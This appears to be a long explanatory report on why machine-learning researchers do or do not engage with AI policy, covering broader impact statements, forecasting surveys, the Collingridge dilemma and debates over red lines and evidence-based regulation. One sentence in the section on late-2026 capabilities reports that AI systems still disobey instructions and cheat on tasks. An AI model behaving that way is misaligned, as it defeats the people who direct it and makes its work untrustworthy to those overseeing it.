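Researchers are also unusually well placed to explain what is uncertain about machine learning. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. An official who hears mainly from company executives and enthusiasts may therefore get an overconfident picture. A researcher could help simply by saying which claims nobody has tested.

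Researchers can take part in governance without changing careers. Reuel and colleagues suggest responding to government requests for comments, joining an advisory panel or helping to write technical standards, as well as working full-time in government. They admit that public salaries are much lower than those in industry, and that extra duties can slow an academic's progress towards tenure.

Officials may ignore the advice that researchers give them. In 2008 the British government's expert council on drugs recommended that cannabis stay in the least serious legal category, but the government moved it to a more serious one. When the council's chairman, David Nutt, publicly criticised the decision the following year, the home secretary dismissed him, and several members resigned. Ministers already had the experts' evidence, so more of it would probably not have changed their decision.

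Simple arithmetic shows when this answer succeeds. Let p be the chance that a researcher's advice changes a rule, B the benefit of the change, and c the effort of giving the advice, measured in the same units as B. Advising is worthwhile if pB is greater than c. Suppose c is 5. If well-informed officials have made only a minor error, B might be 20, and with p at 10% the expected benefit is 2, which is too little. If the officials know less and have made a serious error, B might be 100. With p still at 10%, the expected benefit is 10, so advising is worthwhile. But if those officials rarely listen to outsiders, p might fall to 1% and the expected benefit to 1, which is again too little.

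Policymakers' ignorance on its own therefore strengthens the case for engaging, because it gives researchers more to correct. It is a good reason to stay away only if officials are also unwilling or unable to use advice. Researchers who say "they don't know enough" may well believe this too, but they haven't said so. This reasoning also assumes that the advice is good. Researchers who doubt their own grasp of policy may do better to work with a lawyer or answer only the technical questions than to stay silent.

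### What officials know, and whom governments have hired

Reuel and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments were to govern AI. Embarrassing exchanges at congressional hearings are weak evidence of what the staff who draft the laws know. The US Congress has a few members with computing degrees, including Jay Obernolte, who has a master's in AI. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and has since rebuilt part of that capacity in a science and technology team at its audit agency.

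One study interviewed 15 scientists and engineers in policy-related jobs in American government and non-profits. According to its abstract, they were generally familiar with efforts to govern AI in their own fields, but had limited knowledge of the main frameworks and regulations. Hiring people with technical training may therefore still leave a government short of the policy expertise it needs.

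Officials and researchers also define AI differently. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Huang, Bugingo and colleagues surveyed experts and reviewed policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on a system's technical function, while the policy documents more often compared machines with human thought or behaviour. A law about machines that "think like humans" might therefore miss a simple program that decides who gets a loan. But the difference is weak evidence of ignorance, since a comparison with humans may be easier for voters and judges to understand.

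Few AI specialists have traditionally gone into government. Reuel and colleagues cite American graduation data in which less than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% into the private sector. The data were published in 2017, before the recruitment drives that followed ChatGPT.

The largest of those drives produced teams of a useful size. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 employees that year, though this total includes lawyers, economists and administrators. The Biden administration reported in October 2024 that it had hired over 250 AI specialists across the US federal government. The Trump administration dismissed many recently hired federal workers in early 2025 and closed 18F, a team of government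 technologists.

The numbers show that governments can recruit technical people, but not whether those people influence the law. The British institute tests AI models and advises ministers, but it has no power to regulate. Members of Parliament could vote on an AI bill without speaking to the institute's staff.

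## The objection that policy is not relevant to one's work

A researcher can accept that officials need technical advice and still think somebody else should give it. Someone who proves theorems about learning may see no connection between that work and a draft law on facial recognition. In Gates's interviews, only two of the 28 people who answered on policy called it irrelevant to their work, which is too few to study. There is much more evidence on the related question of whether researchers think their own papers have consequences for society, because NeurIPS made every author address it in 2020.

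### Why a theorist might leave policy to others

Theoretical work is usually far from any product. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) examines why very large neural networks work well on data they have not seen. On a standard form about social impact, the researchers wrote that they were "not aware of a direct path" from their measure to any particular benefit or harm.

Several things must happen before a theorem can matter to a lawmaker. Suppose there is one chance in ten that somebody turns it into a better training method, one in ten that companies then adopt the method, and one in ten that their products then cause a problem no existing law covers. Only one theorem in 1,000 would get that far, so nearly every author who spent a day thinking about regulation would have wasted that day.

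Researchers may also be unable to foresee how their work will be used. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory. In the 1970s cryptographers began to build widely used codes on it. Hardy would have struggled to give a government useful advice about encryption.

Other methods are so general that their risks are those of AI as a whole. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) presents a tool for understanding how neural networks work. The researchers accepted that it could speed up AI development and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", but said none was specific to their work. If they are right, they have no more reason to talk to a regulator than anyone else in the field.

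Societies divide labour for good reasons, and lawyers and social scientists train for years to judge how rules affect people. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that making ethicists write about whether a computer can feasibly implement fairness might seem inappropriate. Making computer scientists write about ethics could similarly produce poor answers and make the subject look easy. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this division of labour, since it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

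### Where the argument is weaker

The calculation about theorems changes when applied to a whole field. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. If one in 1,000 eventually created a problem for lawmakers, that would be about five papers, and nobody could say in advance which ones. This is a good reason for a few people who understand theory to follow policy on behalf of the rest, though not for every author to study regulation.

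General methods can also have large effects because they are general. Engineers have used Adam, a 2014 method for adjusting a neural network during training, to train many of the best-known language models. No harm is specific to Adam, but if every researcher with a general method leaves the shared risks to others, the people who understand those methods best will not discuss them with governments.

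A theorist's knowledge may become useful long after the paper appears, even if the theorist did not foresee the use. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a set of statistics can reveal about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it to protect answers to the 2020 census by adding random noise to the results. Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop this, and in 2021 specialists in the theory filed a brief explaining differential privacy to the court.

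Dividing the labour also works only if specialists talk to each other. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed projects, including risks to society. Most listed minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger effects brought in specialists from other disciplines. Prunkl and colleagues think AI researchers are nevertheless well placed to anticipate uses of their work and identify its technical limits, which could give policymakers more time to respond.

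Policy can affect researchers whose work has no bearing on it. Since 2022, for example, American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions matter to a Chinese university laboratory whatever its research topic, though much less to a theorist who works with pen and paper.

### What authors wrote when NeurIPS required an answer

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. The organisers did not reject papers because of the statement alone, but they asked reviewers to check whether it was adequate. They also allowed for the relevance objection by letting authors write that the statement was not applicable if their work was "very theoretical", or so general that they foresaw no particular application.

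In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers to see how many authors had opted out in this way. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and labelled the 361 shorter statements by hand.

Of these, 74 were ambiguous. For example, some authors implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned a real-world use. The team counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10% of all papers. The total would have been 140 (7%) if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements and 214 (11%) if they had counted all of them, so these judgements made little difference.

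The 60-word rule may matter more, because an author who took 80 words to explain why a theorem has no social consequences would count as having opted in. So the number who made the relevance objection is probably higher than 185.

| Main subject | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
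| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimisation (finding the best solution to a mathematical problem) made up 17% of the papers but roughly 43% of the opt-outs, as one would expect if authors opted out because their work was far from any practical use. The type of employer mattered much less. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers written only by academics and 7% for those written only by company researchers, although the latter figure is based on only eight opt-outs.

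Three-quarters of theory papers included a statement, even though NeurIPS had told theorists they could skip it. Some theorists evidently had something to write. Others may have feared that "not applicable" would look careless to a reviewer and written a short paragraph to be safe. The 90% opt-in rate is therefore weak evidence that most researchers consider their work relevant to society.

### What authors thought of the requirement

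Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had written their broader impact statements. Fifty people answered the survey, which circulated on Slack, e-mail lists and social media. About three-quarters of them had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Respondents were self-selected, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

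Most submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half found it easy. Some theorists found it speculative because their work was so far from practical use. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." More than 75% of submitters believed the statement had not affected the decision on their paper, which gave them little reason to spend more time on it.

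When asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 56% of respondents disagreed and 44% agreed. Theorists split in much the same way as other researchers. If researchers had objected mainly because their work seemed remote from any impact, theorists should have disagreed more often.

The 56% may still have thought that consequences were relevant. According to Abuhamad and Rheault, respondents generally felt that assessing them was important, but were unsure who should do it and how. Some did not feel "qualified to address the broader impact" of their work, which is closer to the expertise objection. This also makes the opt-outs harder to interpret, since authors might write "not applicable" either because they see no consequences or because they feel unable to describe them.

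Abuhamad and Rheault replied that researchers should share responsibility with funders, institutions, conference organisers and users, and could assess consequences together with people from other fields. This answers the complaint that one author cannot do everything, but does not specify how much that author should do.

### What the conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, that year's programme chairs, explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead had to complete a checklist, which included a question on possible harm to society. They could answer "n/a" where a question did not apply, and a "no" was not grounds for rejection.

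The guidelines have since become less strict with theorists. In NeurIPS's 2022 guidelines, the organisers expected many papers to be foundational, but warned that this "does not imply that research has no societal impacts". The 2026 wording, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, keeps the expectation but omits the warning. The organisers still ask authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use, and those who answer "N/A" are supposed to explain why their work has no effect on society.

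The checklist is still mandatory. According to NeurIPS's 2026 handbook, authors do not need to include a separate section on broader impacts, but should still consider possible harm.

ICML requires a separate statement about a paper's potential consequences in 2026, but its call for papers includes text that authors can copy. The text mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may use it word for word if the consequences are the well-known ones of advancing machine learning, though the organisers encourage them to consider whether they have more to add. If a paper is accepted, its authors must also write a summary for the general public. An official would probably learn more from that summary than from the copied statement.

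A researcher can make the relevance objection in a few seconds, and many probably do so out of habit. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the checklists of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. Language technology is generally closer to everyday products than learning theory is, so distance from products probably does not explain most of these answers.

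The difference between the 53% and the 10% at NeurIPS does not show that researchers lost interest, because the two conferences cover different fields and skipping a question on a form is easier than leaving a compulsory section almost empty. Jinnath and Zhao also judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers across the whole EMNLP checklist to be poor, often because they were very short or blank.

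### Important, but somebody else's job

Interviews give a better idea of the reasons for such answers. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities for 30 to 45 minutes each. Nine worked mainly on AI or related subjects. The team chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public.

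All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Eighteen recalled a project of their own that had unintended consequences. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people.

The interviewees' unanimous agreement that consequences matter is weak evidence, because the invitation revealed the subject and few people would tell an interviewer that they do not care. Their admission that they did little about those consequences is more convincing.

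Do and colleagues found four ways in which the researchers, often without meaning to, passed responsibility on:

- They relied on other people to think about consequences.
- They expected their university's ethics board to catch any problems.
- They assumed that well-intentioned research would do little harm.
- They doubted that their work would have much effect outside academia.

The last of these is surprising because everyone in the group had worked with or for companies. Nine had released systems to the public. Several described their work as a step towards future research, but none could say when someone should start considering the consequences. If even people who build public systems feel remote from their effects, that feeling is a poor guide to how remote they actually are.

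A division of labour can fail when researchers rely on ethics boards to consider their work's effects on society. In the United States, these boards protect study participants, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider wider social effects. When researchers leave those effects to the board, nobody is responsible for considering them.

The interviewees also described practical obstacles, such as the lack of an established method for anticipating consequences and the career incentive for academics to publish quickly. One new faculty member felt a responsibility but was "incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". One interviewee did connect the subject to policy, describing colleagues who do their research and "let policymakers or someone else think" about its effects. This is a second-hand account, and Do and colleagues quote no other remark like it.

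Researchers gave similar reasons when Gates asked in interviews whether they would work on AI alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three already worked on it. Those who were not interested commonly said it was not their problem to address, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first, and others felt too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

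The share who were interested is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who thought advanced AI would never arrive or who had rejected the arguments about its dangers. Eleven of the 13 interested people answered Gates's follow-up e-mail. None of them reported that the interview had caused them to do anything new at work, while seven of the 28 respondents who had declined did. These groups are small, and if interest made no difference, the interested group would report no new actions about 8% of the time by chance.

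### From one's own paper to public policy

A broader impact statement addresses how one paper might affect society, whereas governments consult researchers to learn what they know. A statistician whose latest theorem has no foreseeable use may still know that a regulator's proposed test needs ten times as much data. Some of the theorists who opted out in 2020 might therefore have been willing to give advice, so the 25% figure could overstate how many consider policy irrelevant.

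The evidence from impact statements could just as easily understate how many researchers hold this objection. Authors had to write a statement to publish at NeurIPS, and most respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey spent less than two hours on it. Answering a policy consultation is voluntary and rarely helps a scientific career. A researcher who wrote a few sentences about privacy to satisfy reviewers may still consider privacy law irrelevant to her work.

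Some evidence suggests that authors write about ethics mainly to satisfy reviewers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tracked 446 papers that were submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, drew an ethical concern from a reviewer, were not published there, and later appeared elsewhere in a new version. Of the new versions, 217 had no changes related to the concern, 153 mainly changed how they discussed it, and only 76 (17%) changed the methods or procedures in question.

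Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. Some of the reviewers' concerns may have been mistaken, and the study would miss authors who abandoned a project because of a reviewer's concern. But if an ethics paragraph often has so little effect on its own paper, it is unlikely to predict whether the author will advise a government.

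The reasons researchers gave are more likely to carry over to policy than the percentages. People who feel unqualified to describe the consequences of their own paper will probably feel even less qualified to comment on a law, and those who have no time to describe the consequences are unlikely to find time to comment. Leaving the matter to others is more reasonable for policy, because governments employ people to write laws, while usually nobody is employed to think through the effects of a particular paper. Remoteness carries over least well, because it can be a good reason to write "not applicable" under a theorem, but it does not show that the person who proved the theorem has nothing useful to tell a regulator.

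A more direct test would be to check whether the researchers who opted out in 2020 have since signed fewer public letters or answered fewer consultations than colleagues in the same field. The 2020 statements are public and the papers carry their authors' names, so this is possible, but nobody appears to have done it.

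## The objection that it is too early

A researcher may agree that officials need advice, and that she has some to give, yet still think it is too early to give it. Gates's team had no tag for this view among the 28 answers on policy, although interviewees raised it when discussing other subjects. People who call a policy premature may mean that advanced AI is far off, that nobody can write rules for a system whose design is unknown, or that early rules slow research and make mistakes hard to correct. These claims are independent, so someone who expects advanced AI within five years may still think that any law written now would be a bad one.

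### What "too early" can mean

The claim that advanced AI is far off has some historical support. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A government that believed him would have prepared for something that didn't happen. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had started Google's deep-learning project, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Legislators have little time, and AI already causes problems they could address, such as biased hiring software. If advanced AI is a century away, people living closer to it will understand it much better and can write better laws.

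But someone who gives even odds of advanced AI within 40 years may also see a one-in-ten chance of it within 10 years, and people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. Laws also take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025.

The AI Act also shows how difficult it is to write rules for an unknown design. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still debating the draft. It had no single intended use, so they had to add provisions. If the draft had become law in 2021, it would have been a poor fit for the most important AI products of the next few years. The seven interviewees who told Gates that one must first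 know what type of advanced AI is coming saw the same difficulty in safety research.

Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting an outcome and leaving the method open. In 1990 the British Parliament banned researchers from growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, when nobody could yet keep one alive that long. When researchers first came close in 2016, they knew exactly where the limit was. However, AI has no measure as simple as counting days.

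Critics of early rules can also cite the embryo rule as evidence that such rules fix mistakes in place, since many scientists now think its 14-day limit is too short. The American law on e-mail is a clearer case. In 1986 Congress gave messages stored with a provider for more than 180 days weaker protection from police searches than newer ones. Storage was expensive then, and people downloaded what they wanted to keep. Free webmail later made it normal to leave years of private messages on a server, but Congress never removed the rule, even after a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the police needed a warrant. Badly designed limits on AI could last as long. They could also delay safety research, much of which requires capable models.

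Legislators can reduce this risk by giving a law an expiry date or letting an agency update the details. The absence of a law can also become permanent, because companies build products and lobbying operations around the freedom it gives them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British technology scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

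CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are an example. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Choosing another gas would have been cheap then, but nobody knew of a reason to. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then industries worldwide relied on them.

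The dilemma on its own supports neither waiting nor acting early. Researchers who want to wait can point out that a regulator in the 1920s would have had no evidence against CFCs, and that restricting them might have kept people using the poisonous gases they replaced. But by 1974 half a century of investment stood in the way of restricting them, which other researchers can cite as a reason to act early.

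Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, roughly fits this advice. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The first cuts were modest, but the treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened the limits from 1990 onwards.

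A little algebra shows why the cost of a rule matters as much as its timing. Let q be the chance that the rule will prove necessary, c the cost of adopting it early if it proves unnecessary, and d the extra damage from adopting it late if it proves necessary. Acting early is worthwhile if

qd > (1 − q)c, or equivalently q > c / (c + d).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict limit on training AI models would do 30 units of net harm if it proved unnecessary and 70 units of net good if it proved necessary. Adopting it early is worthwhile only if q, the probability that it will be needed, is above 30%. If the corresponding figures for a duty to report on new models were 1 and 19, q would need to be above only 5%. A researcher who puts q at 10% for both policies should call the limit premature and support the reporting duty. "Too early" can therefore be a sensible objection to one policy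 and a poor one to another at the same time.

### Researchers' forecasts in 2022

Of the 97 researchers in Gates's interviews, 73 (75%) said at some point that advanced AI would come. Among these 73, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years, and 18% more than 200, while 28% gave a very wide range. The shares total more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer. Only about 23 of the 97 ever put advanced AI within 50 years, so the belief that it was far off was common in early 2022.

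Another 21 people (22%) thought it would never come, most often because they could not see it arising from current progress.

These beliefs seem to be linked to interest in working on the dangers. None of the people who thought advanced AI would never come were interested in alignment research, compared with 22% of those who thought it would. But Gates asked questions selectively, which left few answers from people who had dismissed the idea of advanced AI. The following counts, inferred from the published percentages, leave out three people who gave no clear view on whether it would come.

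| View of advanced AI | People | No recorded answer on alignment work | Not interested | Interested or already doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will come | 73 | 28 | 29 | 16 |
| It will never come | 21 | 16 | 5 | 0 |

The figure of zero comes from five people. Among those who expected advanced AI and gave an answer, 16 of 45 (36%) were interested. If the five had been just as likely to be interested, there would still have been about an 11% chance that none of them was.

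In the interviews, interest in alignment also fell the later people expected advanced AI, and those who expected it in more than 200 years answered much like those who never expected it. All three people already working on alignment expected it within 50 years. But the direction of cause is unclear, because people who find alignment interesting may read more about it and come to expect advanced AI sooner. The link also concerns the choice of research topic, and someone who would never make a career of alignment might still take an afternoon to answer a consultation.

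Gates supported people working now on the dangers of advanced AI because he thought there was a case that it might be 10, 20 or 40 years away. He had some sympathy for waiting if it was centuries away.

### How the forecasts moved

The best record of how researchers' expectations have changed is the AI Impacts survey, which has asked almost the same questions since 2016. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

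| Survey | Year of the 50% forecast |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two. According to Grace and colleagues, recruiting researchers from more publication venues in 2023 does not appear to have had a notable effect on opinion.

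For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, researchers' forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was only one year. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than humans by 2027. A government preparing for that possibility would act much sooner than one preparing for 2047.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years later than under the first wording, and they could not explain the gap. A researcher who says that advanced AI is a century off and a colleague who says 25 years may therefore disagree mainly because they have different questions in mind.

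Respondents in 2023 also tended to regard the alignment problem as important but not urgent. After reading a short argument that advanced AI would do what people ask for and not what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Some may have thought it was too early to work on it, and others may have thought it was too hard, since 57% rated it harder than other problems.

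AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still relies on the 2023 date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent forecast, from a panel that includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Taking 2050 as the date by which it is 50% likely, the overall chance by then is roughly 40% (80% × 50%).

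The panel's date does not belong in the table as a fourth row, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier, and its members are not a sample of machine-learning authors.

Researchers are not trained forecasters, and some critics think nobody can forecast advanced AI. In *FAQ*, her defence of the survey's methods, Katja Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough but argues that every policy depends on a guess about the future. A government that postpones a law because it thinks advanced AI is far off is also relying on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down.

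### What AI can do in late 2026

One of the 2023 forecasts, about mathematics, can be checked unusually directly. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast was 27 years, the longest for any of the survey's 39 tasks. Experts were still divided in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of those in one survey put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. Live Science reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours.

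AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

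These facts weaken the claim that advanced AI is far off. Researchers who could not see how the progress of 2022 would lead to it now have very different progress to consider. Lifland and colleagues, who are unusually bullish, expect that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. Progress has also surprised more cautious forecasters. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

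None of this proves that machines will soon do every task. Much work is harder to check than a mathematical proof. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to wire a new house ten years before it solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the proof's early arrival is little evidence of when AI will be able to do electricians' work.

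The claim about unknown designs is somewhat weaker than it was in 2022. The systems now taking over AI research are large language models working as agents, and regulators can test them today. But automated research could produce new kinds of AI, so their successors may work differently. Rules about what companies must test or report are therefore more likely to last than rules about a model's internal structure, which could still become outdated.

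Rapid progress does not weaken the claim that early rules lock in mistakes, and may even strengthen it, because a numerical limit goes out of date sooner when the technology changes faster. But rapid progress also makes waiting more dangerous. Chan and colleagues discuss r, a quantity that compares the growth in AI's own research labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI takes over the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, far too soon for a legislature that needs four years to pass a law.

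That condition is very uncertain. Limited computing power, limited data and slow training runs may all hold progress back, and experts disagree about how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. This uncertainty makes planning very difficult for governments, which have to prepare for both ordinary and extremely rapid progress.

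### Whether researchers still said "too early" in 2025

Field and colleagues asked 25 interviewees directly about this prospect in August and September 2025. Seven came from a search for papers on subjects such as AI improving itself, eight from conference workshops, and ten from recommendations and professional contacts. Most had therefore thought about the subject or knew somebody who had. The interviews can show what objections such people raise, but not how common they are among researchers in general.

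Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Contrary to the objection that policy is premature, researchers in 17 interviews worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand, control or regulate it.

Field and colleagues found that researchers were divided over regulatory "red lines", the limits that should trigger a big response if crossed. Some of the objections concerned timing. A researcher who had left a leading AI company said that red lines set too early could handicap beneficial development, but that setting them too late "means they're useless when you actually need them". This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A researcher still working at such a company thought that AI might soon cross any threshold chosen today without much happening, and that the threshold would then look "pretty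 silly". This researcher wanted "a dynamic governance proposal" instead.

Most of the other objections would apply however long governments waited:

- A precise red line, such as a score on a particular test, may not capture the danger that people care about, while a vague one is hard to apply. A forecasting researcher called this "an inherent struggle".
- Verification would be difficult. One company researcher called it "a nightmare" to get people to prove that they were following the rules.
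- It is unclear what should count as AI improving itself, since even ordinary software that makes other programs run faster might qualify.
- Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

Red lines also had some appeal. Another former company researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least easy to see and hard to dispute.

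None of the participants whom Field and colleagues quote said it was too early for policy of any kind. Almost all favoured transparency measures. A researcher at a non-profit wanted people to be able to make informed decisions as the technology developed, and said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". Others suggested giving outsiders more visibility into the systems that companies use internally. This matters because half of the 20 participants who had a clear view expected companies to keep their most capable research systems to themselves.

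In this group, then, "too early" remained an objection to fixed limits. That fits the algebra above, since a reporting duty does little harm if it proves unnecessary. But researchers who find the whole subject premature had an obvious reason to decline the invitation. Others may keep quiet to protect their reputations. One doctoral student said that academics who talk about AI rapidly improving itself risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some researchers who tell colleagues it is too early to discuss the subject may actually be embarrassed to discuss it.

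### Waiting for evidence

Researchers who think a law is premature often say that there is not yet enough evidence. In July 2025, Bommasani and a large group of co-authors, many of them prominent computer scientists, called for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science*. They argued that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to, among other things, encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers who look for flaws.

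The best argument for this approach is that governments can do damage by acting on speculation. If officials regulate the danger that gets the most alarming publicity, they may neglect a better-established one. Rules based on evidence are also easier to defend when a new government or a court examines them.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already criticised earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in February 2025. They value evidence, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. There is little data on a danger that has never occurred, however serious it may be. They also point to the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation. Krueger also worked on the 2025 interviews.

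Waiting for evidence favours delay most when the companies that a law would regulate hold the evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data on automated AI research exists only inside the companies doing it, and that current reporting laws either do not properly cover this work or do not specify what companies must measure. A government that will not require disclosure until it has proof of danger may wait indefinitely if it cannot get that proof without disclosure.

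The two sides largely agree on this point. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study risks, and several resemble the proposals in *Science*. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote both the *Science* article and the paper with Chan and colleagues that calls on governments to prepare urgently. A researcher who believes there is too little evidence therefore has a reason to support reporting rules now, even if she opposes all other regulation.

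California has tried something close to evidence-based AI policy. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. One of his objections was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do, and he asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their report appeared in June 2025, with Bommasani among the main writers. That September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Supporters of evidence-based policy can say that a year's delay produced a better law. Critics can reply that the new law dropped the shutdown requirement, and that a year is a long delay when AI is progressing this quickly.

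The two sides still disagree about what governments should do while they collect the evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare stronger measures, such as ways to slow automated research or pause particular projects, and to activate them as evidence of benefits and risks emerges. Governments would then not have to draft a law in the middle of a crisis. But someone would still have to decide beforehand which evidence should activate the measures, and would have the same trouble defining a threshold as the researchers who tried to imagine a workable red line.

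## Whether researchers oppose AI governance

Researchers who stay out of policy may still want governments to regulate AI. Several teams have asked researchers what they think of regulation, and most of those who replied wanted some form of it, though they disagreed about which. These results warrant caution, mainly because most of the people invited never replied.

### How many reject regulation outright

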